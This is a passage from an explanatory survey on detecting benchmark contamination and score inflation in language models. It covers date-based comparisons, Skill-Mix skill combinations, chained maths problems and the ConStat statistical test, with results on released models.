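To check whether newer tasks were harder, they looked at how well models did when trained specifically for each task, and found no relationship between performance and the task's release date (R² = 0.001). This is useful but not conclusive, because newer tasks with more specialised labels could be harder only for prompted models. A specially trained model learns what the labels mean from examples, while a prompted model has to work it out from a few lines of instructions.

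A release date doesn't guarantee that a dataset is new to a model either. One dataset, made up of statements about US monetary policy, came out after the GPT-3 models' official cutoff, yet they did surprisingly well on it. Its creators had already tested those models on it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then trained on the submitted data. They conclude that comparisons by date will probably detect contamination that raises scores, but will also flag many differences with other causes.

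### What else changes with the date

Some of these other causes are easy to overlook. Roberts and colleagues found that the typical input in Codeforces' public test cases grew from 18 to 38 characters after the cutoff, while in the hidden test cases it grew only from 21 to 27. Newer problems therefore differed from older ones in ways that the difficulty rating did not necessarily reflect.

A gap can also appear because a model finishes fewer of its answers on the new questions. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with a July 2024 cutoff on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of the 30 from 2025. It settled on an answer to 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the newer ones, and when it did, it was right 90.3% of the time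 on the older problems and every time on the newer ones. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of contamination than it looks. The paper concludes that the 2025 problems were probably harder or less familiar. Memory may still have played a part, since a model that recognises a problem may reach an answer sooner.

Researchers can sometimes use a second comparison to check whether newer questions are just harder. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks with known dates in four languages. On tasks from after the model's training cutoff, its score was 19.2 points lower in Java, at 32.8%, and 14.2 points lower in Scala, at 21.6%, but about the same in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the newer tasks were just harder, the OCaml and Haskell scores should have fallen too, although they were already low and had less room to fall.

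Unseen questions are scarce for current models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared nine models' scores on puzzles from an online community by the date each puzzle was posted. Some models did worse on the newest 56 puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, but the standard error of the difference was about 8 points, and only the three largest drops were more than twice that. Scores also fell for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, whose stated cutoffs extend to June 2026, which covers the newest puzzles. The puzzles being unseen cannot explain those drops, so the newest puzzles may just be harder.

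### Benchmarks that keep adding questions

Some benchmarks are designed for comparisons by date. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from three competition sites and labels each with its release date, so evaluators can use only those published after a model's cutoff. According to *SOD* (2026), a paper on training small models, version 6 has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. All of them predate the stated cutoffs of models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so this version cannot provide unseen questions for them.

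GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on LiveCodeBench problems released after their cutoffs. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had OpenAI's o4-mini reword 400 of the problems so that the same programs would still solve them. On the reworded versions, there was no longer a clear decline. If the newer problems had simply been harder, scores should have declined on the reworded versions too. This suggests the models had some memory of the older problems in their original wording, though o4-mini may also have made the newer problems easier to understand.

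The same researchers had o4-mini write 1,643 questions from dated research papers in mathematics and physics. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average did 2.2 points better. But when the researchers blanked out important terms in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in, most did worse on newer papers. Three older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

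The models had probably seen many of the older papers, but this helped them only when the question kept the original text. Zhang, Dev and colleagues also studied 40 papers known to be in the training data of Olmo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the questions that o4-mini had written. Stable scores across a cutoff are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the source material.

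The MathArena project tests models on new mathematics problems soon after publication. *MathArena* (2025) found strong signs of contamination on AIME 2024 and marked any model released after a competition as possibly contaminated. But o3 and o4-mini solved about 88% of the problems from the SMT 2025 competition, which appeared after the leading models were released, so memorised competition problems could not explain most of that success.

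MathArena has since retired its competition benchmarks because models solved too many of the problems and contamination was a concern. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacements, which use recent research papers. For one, ArXivMath, a language model drafts questions from new papers each month and a person reviews them. Each edition leaves the active set after three months, and the tested models have no internet access.

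| ArXivMath score (%) | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores are almost always very consistent between editions from before and after its release, and they take this as a sign that their precautions work. The results in *Test of Time* weaken this inference, because scores on questions that a language model writes from papers may show no decline even when the papers are in the training data. Still, the high scores on recent questions show that the best models can solve research-level problems they are unlikely to have memorised.

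The editions also differ in difficulty. In August 2026, the researchers deliberately made the test harder by choosing more questions that papers had only just answered, so a lower score in August than in June would not by itself suggest contamination. Four of the five models in the table nevertheless had their lowest score in October. Each edition has only about 50 questions, which gives a standard error of nearly 6 points for a model that scores 80%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by 18.5 points between September and October, which is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference between the two scores, so it could be chance.

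## New combinations of known skills

Combining familiar elements at random produces unseen tasks with less work than writing matched questions by hand. A language model's training data contains many metaphors, many logical arguments and many pages about beekeeping, but probably no two-sentence text about beekeeping that contains a metaphor, a red herring and a formally valid argument. Counterfactual variants change the rules of a familiar task, while random combinations keep the rules and change only which elements appear together. A model that could only reproduce its training data would fail on combinations that nobody had written.

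### How Skill-Mix works

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses 101 language skills and 100 topics. Every skill has an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so any large model has almost certainly been trained on text about it. The topics, such as sewing, duelling and the Ottoman Empire, are fairly rare but not obscure. Each test item combines k skills and one topic, all picked at random, and the model has to write a text of at most k − 1 sentences on that topic, illustrating all k skills.

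With N skills and T topics, the number of possible items is

T × N!/(k!(N − k)!)

For N = 101 and T = 100, there are 505,000 items with two skills, about 17 million with three, 408 million with four and 7.9 billion with five.

One sample prompt begins "Write at most 2 sentences in the context of sewing" and names three skills: modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and metaphor. In the sample answer, needles are the keys to melodies and "every perfect stitch would be a note in a harmonious symphony". The answer then moves on to birdsong and Mozart. The grader gave a point each for the metaphor and the red herring but none for modus ponens, because the answer has an "if… then" sentence but draws no conclusion from it.

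GPT-4 did better on a four-skill item about duelling. Its duellist calls the fight a "dance with steel" (metaphor) and says he is as certain to win as an object is to fall to the ground (everyday physics). He must be nimble because most renowned duellists are (statistical syllogism, which applies what is true of most cases to one case), and he would blame any defeat on uneven ground (self-serving bias). GPT-4 wrote one sentence too many but corrected this when asked to check its answer. The researchers tried some four-skill items themselves and needed more than seven minutes for each.

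An answer can earn k + 3 points: one for each of the k skills, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The main score is the percentage of combinations on which a model earns full marks. Each model had three tries at each combination, and the best one counted. GPT-4 graded every answer three times, and a majority vote decided each point. Llama 2 70B also graded answers, but it was more generous, especially to other Llama models. When five language researchers graded a few of GPT-4's answers, they disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4's grades differed from their average.

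| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91 | 63 | 45 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 36 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 25 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Falcon-180B | 20 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Qwen-14B | 11 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Tigerbot-70B | 3 | 0 | 0 | – |

*Percentage of combinations with full marks from the GPT-4 grader, which gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. A dash means that the researchers ran no test.*

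### Could GPT-4 have read the combinations?

Yu and colleagues estimated how many of these combinations a model could have met in training. GPT-4's training data is secret, so they used RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They set aside 17 common skills and had GPT-4 look for the others in samples of three sentences. On average, a skill appeared in at most 1.44% of the samples (pₛ) and a topic in at most 0.22% (pₜ). RedPajama contains at most 50 billion sentences (L). If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the average number of times that a combination appears is at most

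pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

For five skills, this is 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.07, so at most 7% of the combinations can appear in the data. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations that contained no common skills. Even if it had memorised every relevant text, at least 5 of those 12 percentage points would have to come from combinations absent from the data. Yu and colleagues conclude that more than a third of its successes were on new combinations.

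| Skills | Average appearances per combination, at most | GPT-4, full marks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,800 | 95 |
| 3 | 330 | 66 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 48 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8 |

*Combinations without common skills. Appearances follow from the estimates in* *SKILL-MIX*.

The argument does not work for four skills or fewer, because the data could contain every combination several times. GPT-4's score also falls most steeply between four and five skills, where the combinations become rare. Partial reliance on memory would produce this drop, but so would the added difficulty of fitting in a fifth skill.

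The five-skill result is fragile. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same team, estimates that 11% of five-skill combinations could appear in 2 trillion tokens, and GPT-4 may have trained on more tokens than that. On that estimate, the 12% score would be barely above what memory could achieve. The score is also imprecise. Only about 39% of random five-skill combinations avoid all 17 common skills, so if the score comes from the 100 combinations in the main test, it represents about five successes in 39 and has a standard error of about 5 points.

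The six-skill result is stronger. Even in ten times as much text as RedPajama contains, only about 1% of those combinations could appear, whereas GPT-4 scored 8%. But by the same calculation, that score comes from only two or three texts, which GPT-4 both wrote and graded. The result also depends on the assumption that skills occur independently of one another. The researchers could check this only for pairs of skills, and rhetorical devices may cluster in certain kinds of writing.

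### High on leaderboards, low on Skill-Mix

Several models did much worse on Skill-Mix than their places on public leaderboards would suggest. Falcon-180B and Tigerbot-70B ranked above Llama 2 70B on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which included MMLU and TruthfulQA, but below it on Skill-Mix. Qwen-14B scored above Llama 2 70B on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, but also scored below it on Skill-Mix. Xwin-LM-70B had just overtaken GPT-4 at the top of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges whether a model's answers are better than those of an older OpenAI model, but it only matched GPT-3.5 on Skill-Mix.

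Yu and colleagues call this "cramming for the leaderboard". They suspect that developers raised these models' scores at the expense of general language ability by training them on data resembling the leaderboard tests. The data might include semantic duplicates of the test questions, or just many examples of the same kind of task.

The evidence is uneven. Tigerbot's 22-point deficit to Llama 2 70B on two-skill items is far too large to be chance, but Falcon's 5-point deficit could be, especially since Falcon attempted only 30 combinations. Falcon also sometimes put its text under the wrong label, so the grader received an empty answer. Xwin could have come first on AlpacaEval without cramming because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the benchmark had become too easy to separate the best models. Above all, the Open LLM Leaderboard measured how well models chose among given answers, while Skill-Mix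 measures how well they write under tight constraints. A model with clean training data could easily be good at one and bad at the other.

### Training for Skill-Mix

A few hundred prompts would reveal nearly all the skills and topics on the lists, so Yu and colleagues published only ten of each to discourage developers from training for the test. The follow-up by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this secrecy offers limited protection. They divided the 101 skills into 53 literary and rhetorical ones for training and 48 held-out ones, such as logic and everyday physics. They fine-tuned two small models on 13,957 texts by GPT-4 that illustrated one, two or three skills. Each held-out skill appeared in these texts only on its own.

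| Model and training | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, no extra training | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, single skills only | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, one to three skills | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B, no extra training | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B, single skills only | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B, one to three skills | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

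*Percentage of combinations of held-out skills with full marks, from* *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*

Both models became much better at combining skills that they had never seen together. Mistral also improved markedly at combining four or five skills, although no training text had more than three. Practice with single skills accounts for some of Mistral's improvement but little of Llama's on three or more skills. GPT-4 had written the training texts, so as a grader it might have favoured models that imitated its style. Zhao and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus grade Llama's answers on the full list of skills, and Llama's score with three skills still rose from 7% to 57%. They conclude that the models had learned a general "meta-skill" of combining skills.

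Most of this improvement carries over to unseen combinations, so it is not inflation. But it resembles what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task, which also makes scores hard to compare. On four-skill items from the full list, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral scored 19% and GPT-3.5 scored 1%, but this is weak evidence that Mistral had become the more capable model. Training on skill combinations could also hide contamination. If leaked questions had inflated a model's MMLU score, this training could raise its score on skill combinations too, removing the mismatch that Yu and colleagues took as a warning sign.

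Models may not even need to practise skills together to combine them. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught a model new vocabulary items, each improving one skill, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On Skill-Mix, the model could use these items together even though it had learned them separately.

### Chained problems

Mathematics makes grading easier, because a combined problem can have a single correct answer. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined GSM8K problems in pairs, using the answer to the first as a number in the second. In the first problem of one pair, 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of the Scottish ones are female, so there are 6 female Scottish unicorns. That number is X in the second problem, where Peter's locker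 holds X cubic inches and is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's. Zack's locker therefore holds 24 cubic inches and Timothy's 48.

The researchers built 1,200 such pairs and kept the new final answers close in size to the old ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 16 solutions to each altered problem. If fewer than four gave the expected answer, the researchers checked the problem by hand and corrected it if necessary.

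A model should score lower on pairs than on single problems, because it has two chances to go wrong. If its accuracy is S₁ on the opening problems and S₂ on the altered problems when it sees them separately, and mistakes on the two are unrelated, its expected accuracy on pairs is

S₁ × S₂

If a model scores 90% on each problem in a pair, its expected score on pairs is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Suppose it actually scores 70%, which is 20 points below its score on single problems. The multiplication accounts for 9 of those points, so only the other 11 need an explanation. Few reference benchmarks allow such a direct estimate of how much harder they should be.

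The product is an approximation. If the researchers happened to pair hard problems with each other, a model would solve more pairs than the product predicts, and if they paired hard problems with easy ones, it would solve fewer. But the possible error is small when accuracy is high. A model that gets 90% of each set right fails 10% of the opening problems and 10% of the altered ones, so it should solve at least 80% of the pairs no matter how the researchers matched them.

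Most of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested solved fewer pairs than the product of their accuracies on the two separate questions would predict, and small models usually had the largest shortfalls. In four model families, the cheaper model scored about the same as the more expensive one on GSM8K, or slightly worse, but its shortfall on pairs was 2 to 12 times as large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but under 60% of the paired grade-school problems.

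### Leakage, distraction and the second step

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether leaked GSM8K questions explained the shortfall by comparing accuracy on the original problems with accuracy on the altered ones, with each problem presented alone. Most models did about equally well on both, so the researchers concluded that leakage was not a major concern.

However, the altered problems are template variants, so a model that had memorised the methods would pass this test and could still fall short on pairs. Suppose a model would solve 80% of each set without contamination but solves 90% because it recognises the problems and recalls how to do them. The product of its two scores is 81%. If the unfamiliar paired layout prevents it from recognising the problems, it will solve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs. The 17-point shortfall would come entirely from inflated single scores, even though the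 model combined the steps perfectly.

Hosseini and colleagues found more direct evidence for two other causes, one of which is distraction. When problems were paired, several models failed first problems that they could solve alone, even though the first problem in a pair doesn't depend on the second. They tended to overlook details, such as the word "each" or the fact that a quantity was per month.

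The other cause is errors in the second step. Even when models solved the first problem correctly, many did worse on the altered problem than when it stood alone. The difficulty arose when they had to carry over their own answer. The extra text was not the main reason, since placing an unrelated problem first did little harm. The researchers suggest that some models had become too specialised in the standard GSM8K format.

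A training experiment supports that suggestion. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K's training problems, which are separate from its test questions. After 100 training steps, the model had improved on both single problems and pairs. By 400 steps, it had improved further on single problems but become worse on pairs. Training on questions like a benchmark's can therefore widen the gap between a model's performance on single and combined problems, even when no test questions have leaked.

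### Why success is more informative than failure

If RedPajama is a fair guide, a model that could only recite its training data would get full marks on about one six-skill item in a thousand, so a few correctly graded successes are strong evidence against pure recall. A few failures reveal very little, because a model with clean training data would also fail if it could not combine skills, misread the instructions or wrote one sentence too many. Llama 2 70B got no full marks on four-skill items, and its score alone cannot show whether the cause was reliance on recall or one of these other problems.

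Success on new combinations of skills also doesn't show how much a model's scores on other benchmarks are inflated. Leaked questions may have added several points to GPT-4's MMLU score even if it can write original texts that combine six skills.

As in rewording tests, a control with unseen problems would make failure more informative, because distraction and second-step errors should affect public and unseen pairs about equally. If a model's accuracy on pairs fell short of the product of its single-problem accuracies by 17 points for public problems and 5 for unseen ones, inflated scores on the single public problems would likely explain the difference.

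### Skills that models fail to combine

More recent experiments show that models can fail badly at combining skills even without leaked questions. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill trained separately, and then tested it on problems that required both. A program generated all the problems, so the researchers knew exactly what the extra training had covered.

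In one setting, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The combined task was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

Training greatly improved most of the separate skills. Accuracy on one geometry skill rose by almost 70 points from 13%. On combined problems, the model usually improved by only a few points, and on the polynomial task it did not improve at all. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model had learned narrow patterns for each type of problem instead of flexible methods. But they also designed the combined problems so that applying one skill after the other would not be enough, and some require a further idea. For example, the common factor x² + 1 has no real roots,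 so a model that had learned only to look for real roots would miss it. The model may therefore have failed partly because the combined problems were harder.

Reinforcement learning sometimes produces new combinations of skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After training, models could solve puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not practised. They learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, and still had trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)). Combinations that are equally new to a model can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

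Chains of separate problems seem easier to learn than *OMEGA*'s combinations. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) linked problems from MATH's training set in pairs, trained four Qwen3 models on the pairs and tested them on chains of three.

| Model | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 80.4 |
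| Qwen3-30B | 58.5 | 78.4 |

*Accuracy (%) on chains of three problems, from* *Composition-RL*.

Developers can train models for chained problems, as they can for Skill-Mix. The 4B model's score on the AIME 2024 competition also rose, from 23.3% to 30.5%, so the training taught more than an unusual format. The models rarely reached a correct final answer by a shortcut, since only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed combined a correct final answer with a wrong earlier value.

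Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested whether models that can solve each step of a hard problem can also solve the whole problem. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote a plan for each of 354 competition-style problems and answered each intermediate step. Six open models then attempted every intermediate step alone and the whole problem with increasing amounts of help. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every intermediate step but not the whole problem, even when its prompt included the plan and all the intermediate answers. Without the cases that looked like grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%.

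On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, then failed the whole problem eight times when given the answers to both, so mistakes in those steps cannot explain the failure. However, Wang and colleagues never tested the last step of each plan separately, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. Some of what they call a composition gap may be due to a last step that is too hard for the model even on its own.

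They also selected only problems that an early Qwen model had failed as a whole but solved in parts, so the percentages do not apply to mathematics in general. In a small trial with ten programming problems, models succeeded in 6.5% of attempts without help and in 88.8% when they received a plan and working code for the parts, so combining the parts was evidently not the main obstacle.

The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may have less trouble. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) reports that compositional gaps narrow as models grow but persist in frontier models.

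## Separating inflation from difficulty and chance

A gap between scores on two benchmarks can come from inflation, difficulty or chance, and even a small change to a simple question can make it harder. *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* (Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on seven ways of asking for the sum of two numbers, using 1,000 pairs of numbers for each. GPT-4 had written ten wordings, and the study kept the seven that were unambiguous. The model did best when the question began "Find the sum of" and worst when it began "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

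They then trained the model on 700 of the sums, each in only one of the seven wordings, and kept the other 300 unseen. When they tested every sum in every wording, the model sometimes scored higher on unseen sums in one wording than on leaked sums in another, specifically when the two numbers had 5, 6, 7 or 11 digits in total. Each score for unseen sums comes from only 30 sums, so luck may explain some of these reversals. But a researcher who compared leaked sums in a difficult wording with unseen sums in an easy one could plausibly find no gap. If the suspected sums were in the easy wording instead, the researcher could wrongly conclude that a clean model was contaminated.

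The form of the leak also affected the scores. In another experiment, the training data contained each sum four times. The model averaged 71.0% on three new wordings when the four copies were identical, but 61.4% when each copy was worded differently.

### Predicting a score from other models

Researchers can estimate the difference in difficulty by giving both benchmarks to other models. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) bases a statistical test on this idea. It calls a model contaminated if the model does better on the original benchmark than its score on a reference benchmark would predict, given how other models do on both. The test therefore estimates inflation and doesn't show whether the test questions were in the training data. Balunović and colleagues later applied it to olympiad problems.

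They chose 20 reference models from Meta, Microsoft, Google, Mistral and other developers, and added an imaginary one that guesses at random. All of them have a score on both benchmarks. A difficulty-correction function, H, then converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original by matching places in the ranking:

H(x) = F_original⁻¹(F_reference(x))

F_reference(x) is the share of reference models that score x or less on the reference benchmark, and F_original⁻¹ converts that share into a score on the original. Suppose five reference models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% on the reference benchmark and 20, 28, 37, 50 and 65% on the original, though the models may rank differently on the two. A new model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark matches the middle score there, so its expected score on the original is the middle score on that benchmark, 37%.

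The two lists of scores are sorted separately, so the model in third place on one benchmark need not be in third place on the other. If a curve were instead fitted to each model's own pair of scores, the luck in those scores would flatten it. The flattened curve would predict scores that are too low for strong models, making them look contaminated even when they are not. In the researchers' simulations, a version without the sorting gave unreliable results for an uncontaminated model.

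Twenty models give only a staircase of points, so Dekoninck and colleagues fit a smoothing spline, a flexible curve that is penalised for bending. If xₖ and yₖ are the kth-lowest scores on the reference and the original, the curve minimises

Σ(yₖ − H(xₖ))² + λ∫H″(x)² dx

The first term grows when the curve is further from the points, and the second grows when the curve bends more sharply. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, by estimating how well the curve for each value would predict points left out of the fit.

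The estimated inflation is the model's actual score on the original benchmark minus its expected score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark and 72% on the original. The curve converts the 60% into an expected score of 37% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 72 − 37 = 35 points. The difference between the two actual scores is only 12 points, because the reference benchmark is 23 points easier for models at this level.

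### Measuring the uncertainty

Different questions or reference models would have given a different estimate. To find out how different, Dekoninck and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw a new list of reference models at random from the old one, allowing repeats, do the same with the questions, refit the curve and estimate the inflation again. After many rounds, they have an average estimate, d̄, and a value that 95% of the estimates fall below, q₉₅. The lower bound for the inflation, at 95% confidence, is

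2d̄ − q₉₅

For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the average was 8.25 points and the lower bound was 4.48, so about 5% of the estimates must have been above 12.

The p-value is 100% minus the confidence level at which the lower bound falls to zero, so a level of 99% gives a p-value of 1%. In the illustration the p-value is 0.01%, so such a large estimate would be very unlikely without inflation. This is not the probability that the model is clean.

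It is important to redraw the reference models as well as the questions. In a simulation that redrew only the questions, the p-values for a clean model were often close to 0 or 1, because the method treated one particular choice of reference models as if it were exact.

### Rewrites, new questions and other benchmarks

Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three levels of contamination by how far a model's good performance extends. Their presentation slides illustrate the levels with simple arithmetic:

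| Level | Reference benchmark | Example of a model that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same questions, reworded | Solves "What is 5 + 5?" but not "Calculate 5 + 5" |
| Sample-specific | New questions of the same kind | Solves both of those but not "What is 7 + 3?" |
| Benchmark-specific | Another benchmark for the same task | Solves additions but not "What is 2 × 3?" |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rewrites and about 1,000 new questions for each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. For the benchmark-specific level, the researchers used existing tests as references, such as MathQA for GSM8K, but they had none for MMLU.

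They consider syntax-specific contamination the most serious, because the model fails even when only the wording changes. They consider benchmark-specific contamination the mildest and advise caution in interpreting it, since two tests of the same ability can differ in many ways.

### Tests on deliberately contaminated models

To check the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on half of a benchmark and kept the other half as a control. They varied the number of passes, the learning rate and the other training data. They trained 46 of the 61 usable models on the original questions and 15 on reworded ones.

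Comparison with rewrites detected 41 of the 46 models trained on original questions (89.1%), and comparison with new questions detected 60 of all 61 models (98.4%). The best competing methods detected 84.8% and 70.5% respectively, even though the researchers had tuned them on questions known to be clean, which an outsider would not have.

The estimates also followed the true inflation closely, with an r² of 0.94. The true figure here is the difference between a model's scores on the leaked half and the control half. These are some of the GSM8K results:

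| Model and leak | Score on leaked half | True inflation | Estimate from rewrites | Estimate from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, five passes | 92.1 | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, one pass mixed with other data | 69.8 | 50.7 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Llama 2, one pass | 25.2 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Phi-2, five passes | 79.5 | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2, one pass mixed with other data | 59.8 | 12.1 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
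| Phi-2, low learning rate | 60.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

*Scores are percentages and the other figures are points, from* *ConStat*.

In many cases, rewrites revealed only about half of the inflation or less, because the models could partly transfer what they had memorised to a new wording. New questions came much closer to revealing all of it. They failed to detect inflation only in the Phi-2 model trained with the low learning rate, where it was small.

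A high r² is easier to achieve when the true values range from almost 0 to 80 points, and it doesn't rule out a consistent error in one direction. For 17 of the 18 GSM8K models, the estimate from new questions was too high, and the average error across all 18 was about 3.6 points. One possible reason is that training on half of GSM8K improved scores on the other half more than on GPT-4 Turbo's imitations. An error of this size hardly matters when the inflation is 50 points, but it matters much more when the estimate is 3 or 4.

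### What is known about false positives

The evidence on false positives comes mostly from simulations that use one number for each question's complexity and one for each model's quality. Dekoninck and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of several scenarios and report that the p-values for an uncontaminated model were reliable in all of them. Directly comparing the two scores gave many false alarms when the reference benchmark was harder.

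A simulated model has only one kind of ability, apart from a little random variation, whereas real models can be good at one format and poor at another. *ConStat* reports no false positive rate for real models known to be clean.

Some indirect evidence is reassuring. Four of the GSM8K models had trained only on reworded questions, so they had no reason to do better on the published wording. The comparison with rewrites flagged none of them, with p-values between 88% and 99%. Xiao and Cheng (2026) also re-analysed the released data using a simpler measure, the gap between originals and rewrites relative to a clean base model's. Opoku and Banahene (2026) report in *CleanScore* that this measure rose by 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and stayed near zero (−1.2) for those trained only on the official training questions.

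In the same re-analysis, clean base models scored about 21 points lower on rewritten HellaSwag questions than on the originals. Without reference models or some other control, they would all have looked heavily contaminated.

### Findings on released models

Dekoninck and colleagues first tested each reference model against the other 19. None showed syntax-specific contamination. Three of them did significantly better on some original benchmarks than on new questions, and so did Yi-34B, a model outside the reference group:

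| Model | Benchmark | Score (%) | Estimated inflation (points) | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | GSM8K | 39.04 | 8.25 | 4.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC | 69.03 | 7.57 | 4.57 |
| Yi-34B | HellaSwag | 86.15 | 6.51 | 4.40 |
| Yi-34B | ARC | 63.99 | 5.00 | 2.12 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | HellaSwag | 85.55 | 3.64 | 1.56 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.65 | 3.14 | 1.27 |
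| Llama 3 70B | HellaSwag | 86.45 | 3.13 | 1.15 |

Two of these results have outside support. Meta had reported that HellaSwag questions were in Llama 2's training data, and results on GSM1k, a benchmark of human-written questions, also suggested that Mistral models had inflated GSM8K scores. The HellaSwag estimates for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B are less certain because they are smaller than the average error of about 3.6 points for models deliberately contaminated with GSM8K.

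Among the Qwen 1.5 results on new questions, the smallest p-value is for the 4B model on GSM8K, with an estimated inflation of 5.4 points. But this model scored only 6.5% on GSM8K, while the smaller 1.8B model scored 31.2%. The 4B model may have failed to give its answers in the expected format, in which case the estimate is weak evidence about its training data.

The three highest-ranked 7B models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in May 2024 each had an estimated inflation of about 7 points on GSM8K compared with new questions. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could be the cause. The leaderboard had thousands of entries, and developers often combined existing models and kept the combinations with the best scores. Even with clean training data, the top models would rank highest partly because they were lucky on those particular questions.

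### Why Phi's 39 points may be a format effect

The largest estimate for a reference model was 39.5 points, for Microsoft's Phi-2 on GSM8K with MathQA as the reference. The estimate for Phi-3-mini was 19.3 points. Taken at face value, Phi-2's estimate would mean that two thirds of its 58.9% score on GSM8K was inflation.

However, GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while the researchers' version of MathQA requires it to choose an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the Phi models, which are small and trained heavily on reasoning, depend on writing out the steps. If so, MathQA would be much harder for them than for other models with similar GSM8K scores. A single difficulty curve cannot correct for this, because it is based on the assumption that models with the same reference score should score about the same on the original.

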